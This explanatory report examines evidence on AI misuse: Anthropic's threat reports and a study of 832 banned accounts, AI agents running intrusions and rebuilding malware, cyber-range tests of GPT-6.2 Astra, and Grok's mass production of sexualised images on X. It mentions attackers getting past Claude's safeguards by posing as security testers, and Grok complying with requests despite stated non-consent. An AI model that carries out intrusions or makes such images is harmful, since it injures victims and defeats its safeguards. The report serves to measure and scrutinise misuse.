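The campaign now has an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack tactics and techniques. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, describes the group behind the campaign as "a likely China nexus espionage actor" and lists more than two dozen techniques. The entry fills a gap that critics had noticed in Anthropic's report, which did not map the attack to ATT&CK as threat reports often do.

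MITRE's entry does not independently confirm Anthropic's account. Every technique in it cites the same reference, and the wording closely follows Anthropic's report. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's own mapping of the campaign, lists 30 techniques, including at least three that are missing from MITRE's list. MITRE therefore seems to have worked from Anthropic's public material, without access to the underlying records.

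Guru and colleagues also gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's own risk scale. They wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but still named no victims. The November report did not use the term "critical infrastructure", but this may not be a new finding, because the American government counts finance and chemicals as critical infrastructure.

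Anthropic's September 2026 report includes a section of indicators for the Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt their own malware, so the company has moved towards the practice its critics asked for. In it, Anthropic also calls GTG-1002's operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is more cautious than the "high confidence" of the year before. Anthropic gives no reason for the change and may not have intended one.

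The September report also says that GTG-1002's methods have since spread to every type of attacker the company investigates, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone can now download similar frameworks. This weakens the objection that an agent could not have done most of the work in 2025, because the claim no longer rests on one operation. Later attackers also need much less of the skilled labour that Klein described, since they don't have to build a framework themselves.

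## How much AI helps attackers: 832 banned accounts and the intrusions of 2026

GTG-1002 was an exceptional group, so we can't infer from its campaign what most attackers use AI for. Guru and colleagues, who gave the group their maximum risk score, provide better evidence. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and classified each account's activity using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques.

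### How ATT&CK describes an attack

ATT&CK sorts what attackers do by purpose and then by method. A tactic is a goal the attacker has during an intrusion, such as avoiding detection. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. For example, the tactic of preparing resources for an attack includes the technique Develop Capabilities (T1587), and writing malware is one of its sub-techniques (T1587.001). The version that Guru and colleagues used has 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to "impact", which covers damage such as destroying data.

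The numbers let investigators at different companies describe an intrusion in the same way, and defenders can use them to check which techniques they would detect. But each entry describes an action, not who performed it, so a person typing a command and an AI agent running the same command count as the same technique.

### What the accounts used Claude for

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators found them. Guru and colleagues chose them from a larger set of banned accounts because there was enough detail about their activity to map it onto ATT&CK. Someone who asked for one phishing email before being banned would probably have left too little detail, so the study likely over-represents persistent users. Its sample can't be used to estimate what share of all misuse takes any particular form.

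The team summarised each account's activity and matched the summary to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations. The average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques, so each technique was probably counted once per account, however often the account used it.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
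| Developing tools, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a network. The 55.9% for collecting data doesn't show that more than half of these people had broken into anything, because a request to write a program that collects files would presumably count under the same technique as collecting them.

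The low figure for moving through networks has a similar limit. It is the share of accounts that used Claude for that step, and Anthropic's logs would not record an intruder doing it by hand or with ordinary software.

### Adding the factors instead of multiplying them

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three factors: how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and the harm that resulted or could have resulted. Security specialists often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact instead, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Multiplying suits predictions of whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks something essential fails. Anthropic added the factors because it wanted to know which users deserved attention.

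As a simplification, suppose each of the three factors runs from 0 to 1 and has equal weight. A criminal with clear intent (0.9) gets Claude to write working malware (0.9), but investigators find no victim (0). Multiplying the factors gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the criminal goes unnoticed. Adding them gives 1.8 out of a possible 3, or 60 on a 100-point scale.

But adding can rank an attacker who has harmed no one above one who has. A second attacker who scored 0.5 on everything, including damage to a real victim, would get 50, less than the malware author who has not yet hurt anyone. Multiplying would have given the second attacker 12.5 and the malware author zero. A high score can therefore describe either a hazard or an incident, and Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

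The score is also a poor measure of uplift because it depends partly on Anthropic's own judgement of how much Claude helped. A high score therefore isn't independent evidence that Claude helped a lot.

### An attacker with an ordinary number of techniques

The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score. The correlation was 0.27, which means the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Investigators have traditionally taken a wide range of techniques as a sign of a capable, well-funded group, but this would not have singled out GTG-1002. It used 30 techniques, well above the median of 16, yet dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more.

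Technical skill was not a much better predictor of the score, with a correlation of 0.28 after Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself. It also didn't matter whether people used the chat window, the API or Claude Code. How they used the model mattered more. The 54 accounts that used it to move through networks averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, although some of that gap may be built into the score, since an attacker who is already inside a network has more potential for harm.

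Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because it had Claude chain the techniques together and act on the results. ATT&CK has no technique number for this behaviour. The team matched all 13,873 of its observations to the catalogue, but its method recorded only catalogued techniques, so it could not have revealed any others. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add categories for such behaviour.

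This explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on one group. GTG-1002 would also have scored highly on the other factors, because Anthropic considers it a state-sponsored group that broke into government targets. A fairer test would compare several attackers that had similar sponsors and victims but differed in whether they automated the work.

### Whether better detection explains the rise

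Between the first and second six months of the study, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in attackers' behavior, but they accept that better detection may have contributed.

The number of medium-or-higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one rose from roughly 0.5 in the first period to nearly 1.3 in the second. If attackers had not changed at all, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching the serious accounts, relative to the minor ones, in about six months. That seems too large an improvement for detection alone to explain the rise, though it could easily explain part of it.

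Investigators found a median of 16 techniques per account in both periods. If they had simply started recording more detail, that number should have risen. The mix of techniques did change. Looking up the accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12%. These shifts are consistent with either a move towards live intrusions or better detection of them.

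Anthropic also released stronger models during the year. A stronger model contributes more to the same request, so some scores could have risen because AI really did help attackers more, even if the attackers were no more ambitious than before. Anthropic could separate some of these explanations by running the same detection system over the logs from both periods.

The study is even weaker evidence that the number of attackers using AI is growing. It covers only a selection of accounts, so a larger number in the second period would not have shown that more attackers were using AI.

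### A Russian espionage group and its self-repairing tools

Guru and colleagues anonymised the accounts they studied, so their paper can't show what most of the account holders achieved. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail on particular intrusions, including one by the suspected Russian group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its own evidence consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state espionage group.

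The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. After several days' work on the kit, it learned the system's design, who its suppliers were and details of an unannounced product. It took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach the guests' phones and laptops.

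Anthropic says the group targeted more than 20 organisations, a figure that includes planning and reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20, which again blurs the difference between targets and victims.

In July 2026, Microsoft published its own report on the method the group used against hotel guests. This outside support for Anthropic's account makes the intrusion itself more certain, but it can't confirm how much of the work Claude did.

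The automatic rebuilding is the best reason to think AI helped the group substantially. Attackers used to have to write new tools themselves each time defenders learned to recognise the old ones. If agents can do the rewriting, recovering from detection takes much less effort. But Anthropic says only that attackers can "at least in theory" now outpace defenders in this way. It doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how long the rebuilt malware went unnoticed.

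### Data thieves linked to ShinyHunters

The other case involves several criminal groups that Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, although Anthropic doesn't say they copied every record.

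One affiliate specialised in breaking into software companies to reach their customers. After one such break-in, it stole data belonging to about 200 customer organisations. Then, in about 34 hours, it collected from the systems of over 40 companies more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the thieves used one stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

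These are fast thefts, but ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had such agents. Nobody can say whether 34 hours replaced a week of work or a month without knowing how long comparable thefts took the same people without agents. The number of victims doesn't show how much AI helped either, because one break-in at a software company could expose hundreds of its customers long before attackers used AI.

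### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic treats an AI system's autonomy and an attack's severity as separate questions. Some attackers used Claude for advice and for help writing their tools. GTG-20006 had Claude carry out operations while a person made each targeting decision, and the ShinyHunters affiliates let agents work against several victims for hours or days. In several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step.

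Anthropic found that a group of Chinese-speaking hackers ran thirteen agents on a schedule, without supervision, to collect material such as publicly accessible American military documents. This work was highly autonomous but did little direct harm, though the same group also broke into companies. GTG-20006 used humans to choose its targets and obtained the identity records of 300,000 people.

This seems to conflict with the June study, which attributed GTG-1002's maximum score largely to its autonomy. Both can be right if autonomy mostly affects how many attacks a group can afford. Suppose an attack has a one-in-twenty chance of earning $10,000, so it is worth $500 on average. A criminal who has to spend $2,000 of labour on it won't bother. If an agent cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes profitable, although the victim loses no more than before. Anthropic expects more attacks on targets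 that were previously not worth the trouble, an increase that a measure of severity per attack would not capture.

### From use to uplift

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Its case studies describe in detail what a group did with AI, but investigators have to estimate how the group would have managed without it. Investigators who have watched many intrusions can estimate this reasonably well.

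Heavy use of AI can also produce very little. When researchers find a flaw in a program, somebody often publishes a proof of concept, code that demonstrates how to exploit it. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that analysts at the security company VulnCheck, who review this code, had looked at more than 17,800 examples and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of the total for 2025. AI accounts for much of the increase. But fakes made with AI now commonly appear after a well-known flaw comes to light, and the analysts' most common reason for rejecting a submission is that it contains no exploit code. Counting AI-written material would therefore overstate the growth in attack tools, because much of it doesn't work.

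A controlled trial could measure how much AI helps attackers. Researchers would give volunteers of similar skill the same practice network, the same amount of time and ordinary hacking tools, and give a randomly chosen half an AI model as well. If 10% of the people without AI broke in and 30% of those with it did, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. With about 60 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Neither Anthropic's account study nor its threat reports include such a comparison.

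Such a trial would need to include both beginners and experts, because a model could make a beginner a competent intruder and still do little for a professional. It should also test the model alone. If the model broke in 30% of the time by itself, the beginners would have added nothing, and the useful finding would be what the model can do without them. A trial takes months to run and publish, so its result may describe a model that attackers have already replaced. Volunteers in a laboratory also don't risk arrest or need to turn what they steal into money. Threat reports are stronger on both points, because they describe real criminals using current tools.

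### A simulated company with nobody defending it

Tests of a model working alone are quicker to run. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range's designers had reviewed the network's security and had not planted a way in, so a model had to find its own.

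OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

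This is a large improvement over the AI Security Institute's other recent test results. On an earlier, easier range with 32 steps, the first model to finish, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack on a similar company because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching. The AI Security Institute also noted that its earlier ranges had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. A real intruder who sets off many alerts may be removed from the network on the first day. The lack of monitoring is less artificial for a small firm that has nobody watching its network at night.

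Whether the missing safeguards matter depends on which model the attacker uses. Someone using ChatGPT has to get past them, as GTG-1002 did with Claude by posing as security testers, but someone running an open-weight model can remove them. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones, and the gap had since narrowed. If the same lag held for Astra, anyone could download a comparable model within a year, but the institute warned that the earlier results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

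Twelve successes out of twelve are also better evidence about this network than about networks in general. Even on Zero Energy, they are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of problems involving real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

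Because the models attacked the same network, these tests are good evidence that the newer ones are better at hacking. They are also fairly good evidence of potential uplift for beginners, since a person who knows nothing about hacking would have almost no chance of breaking into Zero Energy alone, but with the model would apparently only need to start it. The tests don't show whether a professional would get any uplift, because that depends on how well the same person would have done without the model.

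Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the results led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model qualifies if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general instruction. Because the level depends on what a model can do, a model could be Critical before anyone had misused it.

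The documented intrusions have not yet matched the results of these tests. All the attacks in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. It says its safeguards greatly reduce what those models will do for attackers. Attackers may also have needed more time to adopt them, or used them without being detected.

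### Twice as many flaws

If AI were making attackers much more effective, they might be exploiting more software flaws. Security researchers give each publicly disclosed flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. VulnCheck keeps a list of the flaws attackers are known to have exploited.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of security flaws for 2026 reached 100,222 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, more than double the 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%.

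If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, the number exploited still roughly doubles when the total does, from about 670 of 48,150 flaws to about 1,400 of 100,222. The number matters more to defenders than the percentage, because each additional exploited flaw is a way into somebody's system.

The share fell between 2025 and 2026. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited flaws to its list in 2025, about 1.8% of that year's total. By mid-November 2026 it had added 1,363, which was 54% more than in all of 2025 but well short of double. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) shows the same decline, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

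Despite the steady 1.4%, exploitation accelerated during 2026. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months, or about 83 a month. If it counted the later ones in the same way, there were another 868 in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) concluded from the first half that the effect of AI had been "real but modest", but the figures since July make that conclusion less certain.

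### What the flaw counts can't settle

The percentage is an unreliable measure. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises only the recorded total. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* adds that GitHub and VulnCheck itself have been filling in old records. A falling share could therefore reflect more record-keeping as well as less interest from attackers. Many of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 also date from earlier years, so 1.4% is not the chance that a newly disclosed flaw will be exploited.

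Garrity's count of the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication avoids some of these problems. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024, even though attackers had many more new flaws to choose from. But the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The surge of new flaws may explain some of that fall, because it lowers the average age of the flaws available to exploit.

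Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, so flaws found with AI seem about as likely to be exploited as any others. We can learn little from this about how attackers use AI themselves, because researchers publish their discoveries and say how they made them, while criminals who find a flaw with AI have good reason to keep it secret.

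Google's much narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than 2025's. Google's analysts think attackers are mainly getting faster at exploiting flaws that are already public. They raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to compare a program before and after a repair, which reveals what was wrong with it.

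One of Google's examples shows why it is hard to attribute the rise to attackers' use of AI. An AI agent built by the security company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and the flaw became public in February. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week. AI contributed to those intrusions by finding the flaw, even if none of the six groups used AI themselves.

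## Grok and the mass undressing of photographs, December 2025 to January 2026

In December 2025 and January 2026, the chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures that appeared publicly on the social network X. Outsiders could therefore count them, whereas most evidence about a cyberattack stays with the victim or with an AI company. Four groups of researchers counted the pictures, but their figures differ widely, and none measures how many people were depicted without their consent.

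xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made Grok and owned X at the time. SpaceX, another Musk company, has since taken over xAI and renamed it SpaceXSI.

### From a new editing feature to a partial ban

Grok has an account on X that replies to anyone who mentions it. During December 2025, more and more users asked it to undress people in photographs, according to a timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On 28 December the account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls. The chatbot generates the account's posts, so the apology was not an admission by xAI, but it suggests that the abuse began before X launched a new editing feature. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates that launch to 29 December. The feature let users have Grok alter a photograph already on X by describing the change in a few words.

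Use surged on 31 December, when Musk shared pictures that Grok had made, including one of himself. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reported that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. Musk's posts probably drew attention to the feature, but the feature was only two days old and might have spread quickly anyway.

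On 8 January (9 January in European accounts), X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate, the restriction would have cut output by more than three-quarters, but they could still undress people in photographs. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing for any user. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had already fallen below 10% on 13 and 14 January, so X had probably tightened the filters before the announcement.

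These limits applied to Grok's account on X but not to its separate website and app. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations from Grok's own service and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. This content was far more explicit than most of what had appeared on X. AI Forensics reported images of suspected minors to the French authorities.

Reuters journalists tested the chatbot in mid and late January, after X announced the new limits. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that it still complied with requests for such images when they told it that the person in the photograph did not consent or would feel humiliated. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's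 *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the videos disappeared soon afterwards. Users may have made the videos before June, but Clubic also reports that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

### Making and publishing in one step

A user of a dedicated nudification app has to save the photograph, find the app, often pay for it, upload the picture, download the result and post it. Some people will give up or change their minds along the way. On X, a user typed one reply under a photograph and Grok's account published the altered version in the same thread, where the person in the picture and their followers could see it. AI Forensics points out that the results were public by default, whereas users of an ordinary chatbot have to choose to share what it makes.

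*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report, provides the clearest evidence of how people used this. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies were under somebody else's post, so about 93% of all mentions appeared under another person's post. Not all of these were abusive requests, because people also ask Grok questions or use it to check facts. Bouchaud estimates that at least a quarter of all mentions were requests for an image.

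The public setting probably also helped the practice spread, since every reply showed other readers what Grok would do. It also left the people in the photographs with little control. One performer told Bloomberg that neither blocking Grok nor posting a refusal of consent had any effect, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*. A student who reported altered pictures of herself to X never got an answer. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after the posts were deleted.

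Grok's website could make more explicit pictures than its X account, but the X account caused the global outcry. This suggests that distribution mattered more than any advance in image generation.

### Four counts

The best-known estimate, from the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Conger and colleagues estimated that it made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Bouchaud looked at a sample without estimating a total, and AI Forensics later repeated the measurement. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, counted images for a single day.

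| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic people in sexual situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% of a random sample of 20,000, scaled up to 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
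| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of 20,000 images |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | The same | Under 10% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

The first two totals are more consistent than they seem. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to identify women and the other to classify images as sexual or not. They left out men and described their estimate as conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children.

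Bouchaud's figures offer a rough check on the estimate of 1.8 million. In that sample, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women, so about 43% of the images showed women dressed that way. Conger and colleagues found a similar share, 41%, using different models and mostly in a different week. The agreement makes the estimate more credible, though it could be partly luck. Bouchaud checked just 100 images by hand, which can confirm a share of about one-half only to within ten percentage points.

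Oh's figure of 6,700 sexualised images an hour is harder to reconcile with the others. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share held on the day in question, Oh's data included about 7,900 Grok images an hour, while the total used by Conger and colleagues averages about 20,000 an hour. Oh may have captured only some of the posts, in which case 6,700 is too low. The 85% is also well above the other estimates, so Oh may have used a looser definition or captured an unusually sexual set of posts.

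Oh compared Grok with the five other leading websites for such content, which averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. Grok's rate was about 85 times that. If 79 is the average for each site, the five together published about 395 an hour, and Grok's rate was 17 times their combined rate. The comparison leaves out pictures that people made with nudification apps and kept or shared privately. Oh's figures therefore show that X had become by far the largest public source, but not what share of all such images Grok made.

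### From 20,000 images to 4.6 million

The estimate of 3 million sexualised images is extrapolated from a sample of 20,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures: 12,995 of the sampled images (64.975%) were sexualised, and 101 of those (0.505% of the sample) appeared to show children. Applying these percentages to a total of about 4.62 million images gives the published estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338, with each sampled image representing about 231 on X.

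Another random sample would have given slightly different shares. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n images is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For all sexualised images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/20,000) = 0.0066. Multiplied by 4.62 million, that is about 31,000 images either way, or 1% of the estimate.

For images of children, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.00505 × 0.99495/20,000) = 0.00098, or about 4,500 images either way, which is about 19% of the estimate. The true number could easily be anywhere between 19,000 and 28,000.

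The margin of error is much wider for children because it depends mainly on the number of relevant images in the sample, and there were only 101. Ten more or ten fewer would have changed the estimate by about 2,300. Engadget's figure of one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds is based on the same 101 images, so it is no more precise.

Errors in classifying the images could affect the larger total more than chance. According to Red Hot Cyber, the Center for Countering Digital Hate used a small OpenAI model with an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the model flagged. At that score, the true total would be about 2.7 million if all the errors were false alarms, or about 3.3 million if they were all misses. The estimate of 3 million would stand if the two kinds of error balanced.

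People manually checked every image the model had classified as showing a child. This removed adults misclassified as children, but any images of children that the model missed remained uncounted. The 23,000 figure also excludes an estimated 9,900 cartoon-style images.

Bouchaud's sample was the same size and contained 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire who appeared to be 18 or younger. Applying that share to 4.62 million would give about 7,000 images, which shows how much the figure for children depends on the days and the definition a researcher chooses. The 7,000 is not a rival estimate, because Bouchaud did not claim that the sample represented everything Grok posted, and most of the sample predates the surge.

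### Sexualised images and non-consensual ones

All four counts measured how many images were sexualised, not how many showed real people who had not consented, which is the test for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine users' prompts, so its estimate, as Engadget notes, includes both altered photographs of real people and images of people invented from a text description. Conger and colleagues likewise sorted images by what they showed. Oh's label "nudifying" implies an altered photograph, but the same count includes images that were merely suggestive.

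Some people, including Musk, also asked for edits of themselves. Those pictures should be counted as sexualised images but not as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

A picture that puts a stranger in a bikini against her will is nudification even though it shows no nudity, because it leaves her nearly naked. AI Forensics goes further and argues that removing a Muslim woman's hijab can do the same kind of harm. Counting only nudity would miss most of what happened on X. But counting all swimwear would also include harmless pictures, which can be distinguished only by checking the request and the original photograph.

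Indirect evidence suggests that much of the material was non-consensual. Users overwhelmingly called on Grok under other people's posts, and Bouchaud describes teenagers who asked for innocent edits of their own photographs before men in the replies asked for sexual ones. CIR's *Grok'd* examined 1,625 abusive requests and found that 72% concerned women, and nearly all of those were sexualised. CIR only examined requests it already considered abusive, so its sample can't show how common they were. Bouchaud also infers that most of the people shown were ordinary users or minor influencers, because Google's Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of images. But some of the faces it didn't recognise may not have belonged to real people.

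A proper estimate would require tracing a random sample of the sexualised images to the requests that produced them. Researchers could then exclude images of invented people and of people who had asked for the edit themselves. Some cases would stay uncertain, such as an edit a friend made as a joke with the person's private agreement, so the result would be a range.

If only one in ten of the 1.8 million images of women were NCII, Grok's account would have published 180,000 of them in nine days. Conger and colleagues mention that MrDeepFakes, once one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Researchers found that those videos depicted 3,800 people. Nobody has published such a figure for Grok, and many of its images may show the same women.

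Others dropped this distinction when they repeated the numbers. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, an entry in its incident monitor with a machine-written summary, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of a range, not the minimum. Vergnolle also assumes that every picture of a child the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted as sexualised would meet a legal definition of abuse material, and some of those showing swimwear might not. Consent doesn't complicate the figure for children in the same way, because a child cannot consent to a sexualised image.

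### The company's position

Musk's companies have mainly blamed the users. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone making illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. When X tightened the limits in mid-January, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" to detailed questions from Reuters about the news agency's tests.

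The fullest statement came in November 2026. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes SpaceXSI as saying that people who tried to make such material had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that the company had acted promptly when some succeeded.

AI Forensics found the opposite on X, where plain requests were enough. The two accounts may partly concern different things, since SpaceXSI was referring to explicit images made with Grok Imagine, its picture and video generator, and much of what appeared on X was not explicit in that sense. But Reuters' reporters got sexualised images from the chatbot while openly telling it that the subject objected, which is hard to describe as circumvention. As for acting promptly, X took ten days after launching the editing feature to restrict it to paying users, and 16 days to announce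 that it would stop undressing real people.

Punishing users can't replace preventing the images when so many images are being made. xAI has brought at least three federal lawsuits against people it accuses of abusing its tools, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). It also sends reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Prosecutors can do little with reports that don't help them find anybody, and Harrison Dupré reports that, according to the center, more than 90% of xAI's reports were unusable because they lacked key information.

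### Investigations in Europe and Asia

France opened an investigation on 2 January. Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to restrict Grok when they temporarily blocked it on 12 January.

The European Union's case concerns X's duties under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission announced the case on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one of them had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. AI Forensics notes that X did discuss generative AI in general. By 3 December 2026 the Commission had not announced an outcome.

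In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, later began its own. Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. After X changed its systems, Ofcom narrowed the case in October to illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom is now deciding whether X broke the law. If it thinks so, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*.

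Both cases have a gap in their coverage of Grok's separate service. AI Forensics reported in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's website and app, and Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* says Ofcom can't investigate the separate service for producing illegal images. The regulators can therefore act more easily on the mass posting of images on X, which had largely stopped by mid-January, than on the service that went on making explicit pictures. Vergnolle thinks the Commission could close part of this gap by ruling that a platform's risk assessment must cover any AI service built into the platform.

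### Lawsuits in the United States

California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws, arguing that Musk's companies had misled people about Grok's safety. Virginia's complaint says that the company's published instructions directed Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. It also alleges that X's announcement in January was deceptive because the app and website could still make the images. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total will depend heavily on how a court counts violations.

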